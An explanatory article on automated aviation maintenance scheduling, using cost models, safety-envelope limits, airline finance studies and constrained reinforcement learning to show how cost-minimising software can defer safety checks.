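# Letting automated systems schedule safety-relevant maintenance: safety envelopes and the risk of cost-driven deferral

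## What a maintenance schedule decides, and what it means to hand it to software

Maintenance scheduling means deciding when mechanics inspect, service, repair or replace a machine's parts. On aircraft and railways, some parts can kill people when they fail, so regulators and manufacturers set many of the dates. Operators fit the work around timetables, hangar space and staff. Computers have kept the records for decades. Newer software also proposes dates, and some of it books the work itself.

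The commercial appeal is plain, since maintenance makes up as much as 20% of an airline's direct operating cost, according to *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* (Meissner, Pohya and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, Airbus and Delta Air Lines. The review also reports that the vast majority of inspections find no defect. In a calculation that counts only cost, checks that nearly always find nothing are obvious ones to put off, but some of them guard against rare and severe accidents.

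Deferral means postponing an inspection, repair or replacement beyond the date first planned or recommended. It is often sensible. Cost-driven deferral is troubling because a person or program chooses the later date to save money or downtime, rather than because evidence shows the delay is safe. A safety envelope is a set of limits that the scheduler may not cross, regardless of the savings.

### From wear to failure

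*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), the United Airlines study on which aircraft maintenance planning still rests, uses the example of a bearing in an aircraft's generator. A bearing is a ring of steel balls or rollers that lets a shaft turn. As the bearing wears, the generator vibrates, and eventually the bearing seizes and the generator stops producing power. Nowlan and Heap call the seizure a functional failure and the vibration a potential failure, meaning a physical sign that the functional failure is approaching. The time between a defect becoming detectable and the part failing is the warning period, which engineers also call the P–F interval.

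Ksoulos, Bourdalos and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Markov Model-Based Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Rolling Bearings*, used data from a laboratory rig that wears bearings out in hours. Three bearings of the same type ran at the same speed under the same heavy load, and a sensor recorded their vibration once a minute. Each test ended when the vibration passed ten times its normal level. Two bearings lasted 2 hours 38 minutes and 2 hours 41 minutes, and the third lasted 2 hours 3 minutes. The researchers treated the first 20 minutes of the training runs as healthy and set their alarm three standard deviations above that baseline. They divided the vibration above the alarm into a degradation stage and a critical stage. A model trained on the two longer-lived bearings placed the third in the degradation stage from about minute 10 and in the critical stage from about minute 80. Its estimates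 of remaining life were conservative until the critical stage, when they were close to the actual values.

So three nominally identical parts with the same kind of fault differed in life by nearly a quarter. Lifetimes vary no less in larger samples. In a guide to maintaining its own buildings and equipment, NASA (2008) charted how long thirty identical ball bearings ran before failing and concluded that their lives varied too widely for any time-based maintenance strategy to be effective.

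This is why inspection matters more than predicting failure from age for many parts. The inspection interval is the time, flight hours, flight cycles or mileage allowed between two checks of the same item, and it has to be shorter than the warning period. A common rule of thumb, repeated in Reliabilityweb's *RCM On Condition Task Interval Determination*, is to set it at half that period. Suppose a worn bearing gives 1,000 hours of warning. Checks every 500 hours give mechanics two chances to catch it. With checks every 1,500 hours, a third of such defects would go from first sign to failure between checks, even if every check were perfect. The interval therefore depends on how quickly a detectable defect leads to failure, not on the part's total life.

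A hidden failure is one that nobody notices in normal operation and that only a check reveals. The fire detector on an aircraft engine works throughout every flight, but if its sensor dies, nothing changes in the cockpit until there is a fire. Nowlan and Heap point out that a hidden failure has no immediate consequence. The danger is that a second event, here the fire, happens before anyone has tested the detector. A long run of uneventful flights is therefore very weak evidence that the detector works, and a scheduler that learns only from breakdowns would have little basis for scheduling a test.

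### Fixed dates, measured condition and prediction

The oldest way to schedule maintenance is at fixed intervals, overhauling or replacing a part at a set age whatever its condition. NASA still recommends this where parts wear by abrasion or corrosion, where fatigue changes the material, or where failure is clearly related to age. In complex machines, failure often has no clear relation to age. Of 50 newly installed jet engines that Nowlan and Heap tracked, 21 failed within 2,000 hours, and the failures did not cluster around any particular age.

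In condition-based maintenance, mechanics or sensors check a part, and mechanics work on it only if its condition has passed a threshold. Predictive maintenance adds a forecast, usually of the part's remaining useful life, which is how long it will last before it fails. The bearing model above is a small example.

Airlines use these methods for different kinds of tasks. In *Age and Condition-Based Preventive Replacement Timing for Periodic Aircraft Maintenance Checks*, Freeman, van Kessel and Verhagen explain that tasks against critical failures are mandatory and have fixed due dates, while tasks prompted by a prediction are optional and the operator times them by expected economic benefit. Their method, developed at KLM and RMIT University, handles optional tasks by choosing how strong an alarm must be before mechanics replace a part. It looks for the threshold with the lowest maintenance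 cost per flight hour, balancing the false alarms and wasted parts caused by a low threshold against the failures missed with a high one. In a case study of a compressor on a wide-body aircraft, it cut maintenance cost by at least 6%.

Scheduling maintenance by cost is reasonable for a part whose failure costs only money, but Nowlan and Heap would not allow it for parts whose failure threatens safety. In their scheme, a task meant to prevent a safety failure counts as effective only if it minimises the likelihood of that failure. Only the remaining tasks have to pay for themselves. Problems arise when a program built to schedule optional work by cost is also used to schedule mandatory work.

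### Four decisions inside one schedule

A maintenance schedule combines at least four decisions, and software may control only some of them.

One is when to inspect. Postponing an inspection means accepting ignorance for longer, since nobody knows whether there is a defect to worry about.

A maintenance schedule also decides when to repair a defect that somebody has already found. In this case, the size of the defect being deferred is at least known. Under United's brake instructions, which Nowlan and Heap reproduce, the mechanic measured a small pin that shortens as the brake lining wears. If the pin was shorter than 0.25 inch, the brake assembly had to be replaced. The airline could defer the replacement with approval from a designated office, but only while the pin remained longer than 13/64 inch (about 0.20 inch).

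A maintenance schedule also decides whether the machine can operate before it is repaired. Jet engines have electronic controls with a good deal of built-in duplication, and a practice called time-limited dispatch lets an aircraft keep flying with certain known faults in them for a fixed number of hours. Ingenia's *Adding value through maintenance* explains that this lets the airline do the repair at its own base, and that the period is short enough to keep further failures acceptably unlikely. Nowlan and Heap reason in the same way about combinations of failures. Mechanics must fix a fault before the next flight if one more failure would endanger the aircraft, but the repair can wait for a convenient time and place if it would take two more.

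The last decision is whether to change the interval permanently. Lengthening it is called escalation, and is usually justified by good past results. A deferral affects one aircraft once, whereas an escalation affects every aircraft in the fleet until someone reverses it. For example, Alaska Airlines had lengthened the intervals for greasing and checking the jackscrew before Flight 261 crashed in 2000. Escalation can also happen without a decision. If human planners tended to schedule a check somewhat early, and a program moves each one to the last permitted day, the average gap between checks grows even though no rule has changed.

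One inspection can inform several of these decisions. United's limits for the guide vanes in a Boeing 747's engine allowed another 600 hours before the next inspection if the damage was slight, and only 200, 75 or 30 hours for progressively larger burned areas. The 30-hour allowance could be used only once, to get the aircraft home.

### Degrees of delegation

Engineers have graded automation since Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-step scale, running from manual work to a fully autonomous computer. As Meissner and colleagues recount, later researchers found a single scale too crude, because a system may gather data automatically, analyse it with some human help, and leave the choice of action to a person. Each function therefore needs its own grade. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), now uses four broad levels for artificial intelligence, numbered 0 to 3, based on the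 human's role.

For maintenance schedules the useful test is what happens when the person does nothing. The match with EASA's levels in the table is approximate.

| Degree | What the software does | If nobody responds | Nearest EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays data | Shows condition and due dates | No work gets a date | 1 |
| Recommends | Proposes a task or a date | The proposal has no effect | 1 |
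| Schedules unless a person objects | Writes the plan, which people can change | The plan stands | 2 |
| Decides alone | Writes and revises the plan without human review | The plan stands | 3 |

The important step in automation is from recommending maintenance to scheduling it. Lower degrees of automation are not inherently safe, since a planner who overlooks a recommendation may miss a check the aircraft needed. But a planner who overlooks an entry in an automatic plan may let a bad postponement through, approving it only by failing to stop it. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough without training, alerts and a workable means of override. It also says that a software tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but that a tool relied on in safety-related work without that check should be qualified to a level that matches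 the risk.

In June 2026, EASA proposed guidance that covers Level 3, the highest level of automation, where the human may be absent during operation. The guidance also covers reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward.

Airlines have not gone that far, but their software now does more than recommend. Wizz Air was the first customer for the planning tool on AVIATAR, a platform from the maintenance company Lufthansa Technik. AviTrader's *Wizz Air becomes first customer for automated line maintenance planning on AVIATAR* (2020) reported that every change in flights or maintenance requirements led directly to an updated plan. By early 2026 Lufthansa Airlines had 173 aircraft in what it called a "soft go-live" of the same kind of planning. Stefan Guigas, a senior project manager there, explained in Aircraft IT (2026) that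 the software bundles jobs that share a step, such as two filter changes that each require an engine run afterwards, and assembles them into work packages for the regular checks. It created the packages he showed "fully automatically, with no clicks at all".

Guigas also said that the process is not fully automated and humans remain responsible for the work package. Planners can change what the software has built, and the airline asks them to edit the description when they do, so that colleagues know a person has worked on it. A lock being developed at the time would let planners fix a job to a given package and date. Presumably they want it because a plan that recalculates at every change can undo what they have settled. This puts the system at the third degree, scheduling unless a person objects, but only for the timing and grouping of work. Guigas describes no role for it in lengthening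 intervals or in clearing aircraft to fly with known defects. Aer Lingus has tried a product with a similar purpose. Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI Powered Maintenance Planning* mentions automatic scheduling and drag-and-drop tools that let staff adjust the result.

### The parts of a safety envelope

A safety envelope is a set of limits on time, condition and risk that a scheduler may not exceed, though it may choose freely within them. The envelope needs four parts to work.

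The scheduler needs the limits themselves, set as hard constraints that it cannot break for any saving. If a limit is only a penalty, the scheduler weighs it against other costs and will break the limit when the saving is large enough. United's 13/64 inch was a hard constraint, and the airline had some freedom to suit its own convenience only above it.

A safety envelope needs measurements, because a limit on wear has no effect if nobody measures the wear. For a hidden failure, the check itself is the measurement, so a scheduler that can postpone the check can also withhold the data needed to enforce the limits on its decisions.

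Software that schedules maintenance needs a fallback for when a measurement is missing or looks bad. Meissner and colleagues report that IATA, the airlines' trade association, holds that operators must be able to opt out of any automated health monitoring and return to something such as the traditional scheduled tasks. An automatic return is called reversion. Nowlan and Heap applied the same principle before such software existed, classing a failure as critical unless there was proof that it could not affect safety.

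Someone other than the scheduler must have the authority to change the limits. In aviation, an operator that wants sensor data to replace or alter a required task must first get the regulator's permission, called a maintenance credit. The rules also classify tasks by the consequences of failure, which affects how far anyone may move them. If the scheduler could adjust its own limits, it would still be trading safety against cost, only indirectly, and so would a manager whose budget pays for the checks.

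The limits can still be wrong, because they rest on estimates of warning periods, and those estimates come from parts that vary as much as the bearings did. An envelope with a badly chosen interval will enforce the wrong date.

The evidence on how deferral arises and whether safety envelopes contain it varies in kind and strength. Mathematical models can prove what a cost-minimising scheduler will do under stated assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit a real fleet. Simulations allow more realistic detail, but the researcher chooses the cost of failure. Accident investigations reconstruct closely how particular delays, mostly ones that people chose, ended in disaster, but they cannot show how many similar delays ended harmlessly. Current rules establish what operators may do, but actual practice can differ. A field trial on American railways provides measured results for one technology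 under a regulator's supervision. Audits of maintenance software in service and experiments with its users come closest to answering the question, but neither can directly measure the effect on severe accidents, which are too rare.

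## Mathematical models: why a scheduler told to cut costs puts safety checks off

Simple algebra shows when a program that minimises cost will postpone a safety check and when it will drop the check altogether. The model below is the simplest delay-time model, named after "delay time", a term maintenance engineers use for the warning period.

### The cheapest interval between checks

Suppose defects appear in a part at an average rate of λ per flight hour, and each takes exactly h hours to turn into a failure. Mechanics check the part every T hours. A check costs c_i and always finds a defect if there is one. Repairs are immediate, and their cost is small enough to ignore. A failure costs c_f.

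If T is no longer than h, at least one check falls within every warning period and the part never fails. The only expense is then the checks, which cost c_i/T per flight hour, and this falls as T grows. A cost-minimising program therefore never checks more often than once every h hours.

If T is longer than h, some defects slip through. Any defect that appears in the first T − h hours after a check will become a failure before the next one. Defects are equally likely at any moment, so the share that slips through is (T − h)/T, and the cost per flight hour is:

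C(T) = c_i/T + λ·c_f·(T − h)/T

Collecting the terms that contain T gives:

C(T) = λ·c_f + (c_i − λ·c_f·h)/T

The cheapest interval now depends only on the sign of the bracket. If c_i is less than λ·c_f·h, the bracket is negative, a longer interval costs more, and the cheapest choice is T = h. If c_i is greater, every extension saves money and the cheapest choice is never to inspect. The cheapest choice therefore switches straight from T = h to never inspecting, with no interval in between, when c_f falls below c_i/(λh).

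With a defect rate of one in a million flight hours, a warning period of 1,000 hours and a check that costs $5,000, only one check in a thousand finds a defect, so catching one costs $5 million. Checking therefore saves money only if a failure costs more than $5 million. A program that minimizes cost will schedule the checks if it counts a failure as a $1 billion accident, but not if it counts the same failure as a $3 million loss to the operator.

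| Interval between checks | Cost per flight hour if a failure counts as $3 million | Cost per flight hour if a failure counts as $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 2,000 hours | $4.00 | $502.50 |
| 5,000 hours | $3.40 | $801.00 |
| 10,000 hours | $3.20 | $900.50 |
| Never | $3.00 | $1,000.00 |

In the $3 million column the cost falls at every step, so even a program limited to small increases in the interval would keep lengthening it. Both programs calculate correctly and differ in only one input, which a person had to choose. Abandoning the check saves only $2 per flight hour.

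### Varying warning periods and late repairs

Real warning periods vary, as the test bearings did. Mechanics miss defects, parts become more prone to defects with age, and repairs wait for hangar space. A check can also do damage.

In *Delay-time modelling of a critical system subject to random inspections*, Scarf, Cavalcante and Lopes let the warning period between defect and failure vary at random. Their imaginary part typically runs for about ten units of time before a defect appears, and for two more on average before it fails. If replacing a defective part costs 1, a check 0.04 and a failure 5, the cheapest interval between checks is 0.725. If a failure costs 2.5 instead, the cheapest interval roughly doubles to 1.444, and the average time between failures drops from 58.3 to 33.5. As in the simple model, understating the cost of failure leads to less frequent checks, but the change here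 is gradual rather than abrupt.

Scarf and his co-authors also compared regular checks with checks made at random moments, such as whenever production happens to stop. If these opportunistic checks are free and as frequent on average as the regular ones, total cost falls by 6%, but the time between failures falls from 58.3 to 36.1. When warning periods are nearly constant, regular checks work very well, and replacing them with opportunistic ones cuts the time between failures much more, from about 406 to 42. In the first case, free checks that came twice as often as the regular ones were a quarter cheaper overall and slightly safer. But a scheduler that only has to respect an average interval can leave some very long gaps, so a useful limit has to apply to the longest gap.

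Delaying a repair after a defect has been found is a separate problem. Shipowners sometimes postpone repairing cracks because the ship is out of reach or because it is cheaper to repair several together. Zou, Banisoleiman and González (2018), in *Probabilistic Maintenance Optimization for Fatigue-critical Components*, modelled cracks in a welded joint on a ship with a 20-year life and a single planned inspection. With a magnetic inspection at the best time and immediate repair of any crack found, the joint had about a 0.4% chance of failing by the end of its life. Waiting four years to repair the crack raised that to 1.5%, which was higher than the 0.8% for repairing the joint in year ten without inspecting it.

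### Harm that falls on other people

The simple model depends mainly on c_f, the cost of a failure, and the operator's own accounts are a poor guide to it. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic pressures on airlines' safety performance*, cites a 1988 estimate by Borenstein and Zimmerman that a crash cost an airline's shareholders about 1% of their equity on average, or $4.5 million. That is far less than the cost to society. It also happens to be just under the $5 million below which the program in the worked example stops scheduling inspections, although the two figures are in dollars of different decades.

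Limited liability lowers the figure further for a company in trouble. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so if an airline has $3 million of equity left, a crash can cost its owners at most $3 million. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, lists this among the reasons why a financially weak airline might spend too little on safety. Rose also notes that passengers, employees and insurers have reason to penalise an unsafe airline, through lower fares, higher wages and higher premiums. But they can only respond to what they know, and outsiders rarely learn that an airline has postponed a check.

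### Clean records and what they prove

Even a program with the right value for c_f needs an estimate of λ, and severe failures are too rare to estimate it from. If an event happens at rate λ, the chance of seeing none in N hours is e^(−λN). That chance is 5% when λN equals ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. So after N hours without an event, the rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence.

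A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, takes ten years to fly 3 million hours, and a decade without an event would only just rule out rates above one in a million. A program that divides events by hours estimates λ as zero after the first clean year, and at that rate no failure is expensive enough to justify a check. A more cautious estimate might use the upper limit on λ. After a million clean hours that limit is three in a million, which lowers the failure cost above which inspection is worthwhile to about $1.7 million, so even the program with the $3 million failure inspects. The same clean record can therefore support checking every 1,000 hours or never checking at all, depending on which estimate the program uses.

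Airlines also use clean records to justify escalation. Suppose a review finds that the last 500 checks, made at 1,000-hour intervals, turned up nothing. If the true defect rate is one per million hours, there was still a 61% chance of that result. More seriously, a clean record gives no information about h, because nobody has seen a defect grow.

If the airline then doubles the interval to 2,000 hours, half of all defects will end in failure. That is one failure in 2 million flight hours, so a fleet of 100 aircraft would go nearly seven years on average before a failure. In that time the airline could hold another review, find another clean record and extend the interval again.

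### Discounting the future

Programs that plan over long periods usually discount future costs, multiplying each one by a factor slightly below one for every time step until it falls due. A loss of 10,000 that is 800 steps away counts as about 4,490 with a factor of 0.999, but as 3.2 with a factor of 0.99.

Engineers who build learned schedulers set the discount factor partly for technical reasons, since it keeps long sums finite and makes training more stable, and they may not think of it as a decision about safety. Yet if one step is a day, a factor of 0.99 shrinks a loss one year away to less than 3% of its size. Ordinary financial discounting is much milder. Zou and his co-authors use the standard formula, which divides a cost t years ahead by (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual interest rate. At 5% interest, a loss a year away keeps 95% of its value. Zou and his co-authors set the rate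 to zero in their own calculations so that the results would reflect the maintenance strategy and not an economic assumption.

Discounting most undervalues early prevention, such as lubrication. If greasing a joint costs 50 today and prevents a loss of 10,000 in 800 steps' time, a program with a discount factor of 0.99 per step values the prevented loss at 3.2 and skips the grease. Once the joint has worn to within 20 steps of failing, the same loss counts as about 8,180, and the program books an urgent repair. Anyone who watched only how it handled urgent defects would think it scheduled maintenance well. But a worn part may give no detectable warning, in which case greasing was the only chance to prevent the failure.

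### Drift towards the boundary

Organisations put off safety work long before software planned it. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) gave an influential account of how this happens without anyone deciding to be unsafe. He described work as movement within a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload is more than staff will accept beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

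Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff save effort to avoid overwork. Daily practice also varies as people adapt to local conditions, which Rasmussen compared to the random movements of gas molecules. This variation has no overall direction by itself, but both pressures push it towards the safety boundary, producing a systematic migration.

Dangerous systems have several layers of protection, so when one layer lapses, nothing visible happens and people seldom notice. Whether the lapse is dangerous depends on what people in other departments have done to the other layers, and no single person sees them all. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had decided on its equipment, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking procedure at different times, each trying to be efficient within one part of the business. In his view, after years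 of such decisions, an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour can set off an accident that something else would otherwise have set off.

Postponing a check is a lapse of this kind. An automated scheduler has no workload of its own to reduce, so only the cost pressure affects it, but more directly than it affects people. Planners may take years to discover that they can postpone a check without visible consequences, while a program that searches thousands of schedules for the cheapest can find the same postponement on its first run.

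Rasmussen was sceptical of two common remedies. Safety campaigns counter the pressure only while someone keeps them going, and people tend to use up any extra margin that engineers add. He preferred to make the boundary explicit and visible, arguing that working close to a known limit may be safer than demanding a wide margin that erodes unpredictably. This is close to the idea of a safety envelope.

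His account of accidents is conceptual and contains no measured quantities. It also draws on disasters, so it cannot show how many organisations face the same pressures but stop before they become unsafe. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation based on his account that reproduces the drift in a variety of scenarios. The simulation is evidence that the mechanism is coherent, but it does not show how common the mechanism is.

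### When postponing a check is right

Not every deferral is a mistake. Most checks find nothing, and Meissner and colleagues argue that such checks use up limited resources unnecessarily. In the worked example, an airline spends $5 million for each defect it catches. It might prevent more deaths by spending that money on pilot training or newer aircraft, both of which Rose counts as investments in safety. But a program instructed to cut maintenance costs does not move the savings into training, so somebody else has to do it.

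A stronger argument is that checks can cause failures. To inspect many parts, mechanics have to open an assembly that was working, and they may leave a fastener loose or let in dirt. Scarf and his co-authors exclude this possibility from their model, as most simple models do, but it is easy to put back. Let p be the chance that a check introduces a fault that causes a failure before the next check. Each check then costs c_i + p·c_f, and inspecting every h hours beats never inspecting only if:

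c_i + p·c_f < λ·h·c_f

With the earlier figures, λh is 1 in 1,000. If one check in 2,000 causes a failure, the value of c_f at which the decision flips rises from $5 million to $10 million. If more than one check in 1,000 causes a failure, the checks cause more failures than they prevent, and no value of c_f can justify them.

In that last case the safest schedule has fewer checks, and choosing it for that reason is not cost-driven deferral. An airline can also test whether a check causes failures. By the rule of three over N, about 3,000 checks without a resulting failure would show that the check causes failures less than one time in a thousand. Estimating a defect rate of one in a million hours takes far more data. It is therefore reasonable to ask an operator for this evidence if it wants to drop a check because it is intrusive.

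### Do airlines' finances predict their accidents?

If financial pressure leads airlines to postpone safety work, poorer airlines should have more accidents, other things being equal. Researchers have looked for this pattern since at least 1979.

Rose's study, the usual starting point, relates accidents at 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 to each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin matters because an accident can itself reduce profits. Rose also allowed for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan flying, and changes over time. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) went with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

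The basic estimate fell just short of statistical significance at the conventional 5% level. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which counts against the idea that good managers are simply good at both profit and safety. The effect seemed to come mainly from smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear link between profit and accidents for the largest ones. The difference by airline size was sharper in reports of less serious incidents. One extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer incidents among small airlines, while higher profits were associated with more reported incidents among large ones. Rose suggests that regulators may watch large airlines more closely, which would leave them less freedom to vary their safety spending.

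Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, again found more accidents at less profitable American airlines, especially the smaller regional ones. Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues (2020), in *Financial performance and safety in the aviation industry*, also found more accidents at less profitable airlines, using data on 110 airlines in 26 countries between 1990 and 2009.

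Stamolampros studied the whole American airline industry month by month from 1990 to 2014. A 10% rise in the price of jet fuel was followed three months later by 8–9% more accidents and serious incidents. To find out why, Stamolampros used violations of workplace safety rules as a proxy for managers' decisions, and employees' online reviews as a proxy for staff stress. Only the violations helped to predict accidents, which suggests that managers' decisions played a part. The result is suggestive at best, because workplace violations are a loose proxy for how an airline maintains its aircraft, and the fuel effect was significant only at the three-month lag.

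Other researchers have found no link, or a more complicated one. *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents using zero-inflated and over-dispersed panel data* (Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez, 2024) lists Golbe (1986) and Adrangi and colleagues (1997) among those who found none. Rose attributed the early null results, including Golbe's, to small samples.

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found a different pattern in data on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the university, accident risk was highest when an airline was close to its profit target. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that results were above or below the target. Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a target, but thinks that people take more risks when a goal is close. If so, an airline in deep financial trouble may be safer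 than one about to have an acceptable year, which a lack of money alone would not easily explain.

Pérez-Granja and his co-authors studied quarterly data on 94 American airlines from 1991 to 2018. With the standard statistical method, more profitable airlines had more accidents, the reverse of Rose's result. When the researchers then used a method designed for data that are mostly zeros, profitable airlines were less likely to have any accident in a given quarter, but tended to have more accidents in the quarters when they had any. The second result is based on few cases, because only 8% of the quarters with an accident had more than one. Profitable airlines' accidents caused fewer deaths, and profit had no relationship with minor incidents.

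The evidence on maintenance spending conflicts. Fardnia and colleagues found fewer accidents at airlines that spent more on aircraft maintenance and overhaul, whereas Pérez-Granja and colleagues found no significant effect of maintenance cost per flight. Spending is also an awkward measure because an old fleet costs more to maintain than a new one, and a postponed check appears in the accounts only as lower spending. Rose lacked adequate data to measure investment in safety directly and instead examined the relationship between profits and accidents. Late inspections could explain such a link, but so could less training or older aircraft.

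## Mathematical models: how a safety envelope bounds deferral

Inside a safety envelope, a program still looks for the cheapest schedule, but only among those that respect the limits. Engineers write these limits in several forms, and the hypothetical part from the cost model can show how each one works. Defects still arise once in a million flight hours and take 1,000 hours to cause a failure, but mechanics now find a defect with probability 0.8 at each check, independently of the other checks.

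### A maximum interval

The simplest limit is a longest permitted gap between checks. Reliabilityweb reproduces the rule that the US Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) gives for failures that threaten safety:

I = h/n, where n = ln(P_acc)/ln(1 − θ)

Here I is the inspection interval, h is the warning period, and n is the number of checks that must fall within the warning period. θ is the chance that one check finds the defect, and P_acc is the acceptable chance that all n checks miss it.

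Suppose a regulator wants fewer than one failure in 100 million flight hours. Defects arise 100 times as often as that, so the checks may miss at most one defect in 100 (P_acc = 0.01). The formula gives n = 2.86, which rounds up to three checks. The probability that all three miss a defect is 0.2³ = 0.008, so the part fails 0.8 times per 100 million flight hours. To fit three checks into every warning period, the interval must be at most 333 hours.

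Rounding 2.86 checks up to three matters because at an interval of 350 hours (1,000 divided by 2.86), about one defect in seven would get only two checks, and the part would fail 1.2 times per 100 million hours. If the operator stretches the interval to 1,000 hours, every defect gets a single check and the part fails 20 times per 100 million hours. Tripling the interval, so that each defect gets one check instead of three, raises the failure rate 25-fold, because each lost check multiplies the missed defects by five.

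### A limit on condition

Where mechanics can measure wear, the limit can apply to the part's condition:

x_repair = x_fail − g·T − e

A part fails when its wear reaches x_fail. If wear grows by at most g per hour, checks are T hours apart and the largest measurement error is e, mechanics have to repair the part once its measured wear reaches x_fail − gT − e. For example, suppose a crack becomes dangerous at 10 mm, grows by at most 1 mm per 100 hours, is checked every 300 hours and may be 1 mm longer than it measures. Mechanics then have to repair it once it measures 6 mm.

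The growth rate in the formula has to be the fastest the crack can reach before the next inspection. Under Paris's law, the standard crack-growth formula that Zou and colleagues use for their ship, a crack twice as long grows almost three times as fast. The threshold also depends on the interval between inspections. If a program stretches the interval to 500 hours but leaves the threshold at 6 mm, a crack that has just passed one inspection can reach 12 mm before the next.

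### A ceiling on the probability of failure

A regulator can also limit the risk itself and let the program calculate the dates. Aven and Castro (2009), in *A delay-time model with safety constraint*, look for the inspection interval with the lowest discounted cost under two such limits. One caps the probability of at least one failure within a set period, and the other caps the fraction of time the system spends in a defective state.

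Lengthening the interval between checks raises the risk of failure much more than it raises the share of time spent flying with a defect. In the cost model, a fleet of 100 aircraft flies 6 million hours in 20 years. If the hypothetical part is checked every 1,000 hours instead of every 333, the chance that it fails at least once in those 20 years rises from about 5% to 70%. The time spent flying with a defect rises only from about one hour in 4,000 to one in 1,700. A cap on defective time therefore gives weak protection against failure unless the regulator sets it very low.

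Aven and Castro also derive the conditions under which a limit changes the cheapest interval and so raises costs. Otherwise, the cheapest interval already meets the limit, so the limit adds no cost.

Their earlier paper, *A minimal repair replacement model with two types of failure* (2008), applies a safety constraint to the timing of replacement. It uses "minimal repair", which gets a part working again without making it any younger, so the failure rate can go on rising with age. If dangerous failures arrive at rate r(t) at age t, the chance of at least one by age A is:

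1 − exp(−∫₀ᴬ r(t) dt)

A limit on this chance sets a maximum age for the part. If r(t) rises in proportion to age, doubling the replacement age roughly quadruples this chance when it is small.

Ferrari, Ocampo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Inspection Intervals Through Risk Evaluation in Aircraft Structures*, apply a ceiling on the risk of catastrophic failure, one in 10 million per flight, to Swiss F/A-18 fighters. Inspectors had found a crack at a hole in a former, one of the frames that shape the fuselage. Without inspections, the calculated risk passed the ceiling at about 4,400 flight hours, short of the intended life of 6,000. The engineers then simulated inspections every 400 hours from that point. Each inspection lowered the risk, but later ones lowered it by less, and the 400-hour interval was too long to keep the risk acceptable. The engineers recommended starting earlier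 or inspecting more often.

The same method also justified a longer interval. After mechanics found cracks in a bell crank, a lever in the in-flight refuelling mechanism, the operator had shortened its inspection interval. The lever's failure does not threaten the aircraft's airworthiness, and the calculated risk on the longest schedule was within the limit and only marginally higher than on the shortest. Both cases only demonstrate the method, because Ferrari and colleagues altered the sensitive data before publication. In the first case, where the risk calculation shortened the interval, they also had no detection figures for the actual inspection and used a generic curve.

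### The constrained decision process

A real scheduler makes many linked decisions, and each one affects the next. A Markov decision process describes such a problem by its possible states, the actions available in each, their costs, and the probabilities of what happens next. The constrained version adds a bound on expected harm:

minimise E[Σ γᵗ·c_t] subject to E[Σ γᵗ·d_t] ≤ α

At each step t, c_t is the cost and d_t is the harm. γ is the discount factor, α is the bound, and E is the average over all possible outcomes.

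The usual way to solve it is with a Lagrange multiplier, μ, which acts as a price on harm. The program finds the schedule that minimises E[Σ γᵗ·(c_t + μ·d_t)] and compares the expected harm with α. It raises μ if the harm is too high and lowers it, though never below zero, if there is room to spare. It repeats these steps until the schedule and μ settle. The program thus finds the price of failure that makes the schedule meet the bound, so nobody has to supply it. In the worked example, where each check costs $5,000, an operator might count a failure as a $3 million loss, but the multiplier would rise until a failure weighed as much as a $156 million loss.

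Andriotis and Papakonstantinou (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information*, applied this to a hypothetical network of ten deteriorating components over 50 years. Inspections were imperfect and correctly identified major damage 70% of the time. Each component had its own neural network, which learned when to inspect, repair or replace it. Without constraints, the best conventional policy cost 42% more than the learned policy, which also involved more frequent inspections than its closest competitors.

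The researchers then tried nine budget limits and nine risk limits. The software could never exceed the budget, but it had to meet the risk limit only on average. As the budget tightened, the software cut inspections first, to save money for major repairs. Reducing the five-year budget from 20% to 15% of the cost of rebuilding the system raised risk considerably but barely changed total maintenance spending over the 50 years. In one run a component failed in year 38 and stayed broken until year 40, when the next budget began. An operator that caps spending without requiring a minimum level of inspection can expect inspections to be cut first.

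Tighter risk limits led to much more maintenance but not more inspection, since frequently replaced parts need less inspection. The strictest limits required replacements so frequent that the researchers called them unrealistic in practice. Their risk limit also discounted future harm by 2.5% a year, so harm in year 40 counted for little more than a third as much as the same harm today. They show that removing the discount and counting only failures makes the limit a cap on the lifetime probability of failure.

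### Why average risk differs from a hard limit

A bound on average risk allows some items to be much less safe than others. In the worked example, an airline could keep 15 of every 16 aircraft on a 333-hour interval and the last on a 500-hour interval. The average would be exactly one failure per 100 million hours, but the last aircraft would have four times that rate. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou note that the best policy under constraints may involve random choice, so a program might in effect pick that aircraft at random.

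The gap widens when some checks cost more than others. Suppose four aircraft in a fleet of 100 are based far from a hangar, and each check on them costs more than $60,000 because the aircraft has to fly there empty. The airline then saves money by checking those four every 1,000 hours and the other 96 every 250 hours. The fleet averages 0.95 failures per 100 million hours, which is within the bound, but the four remote aircraft fail at 20 times the permitted rate. A hard limit of 333 hours between checks on every aircraft prevents this.

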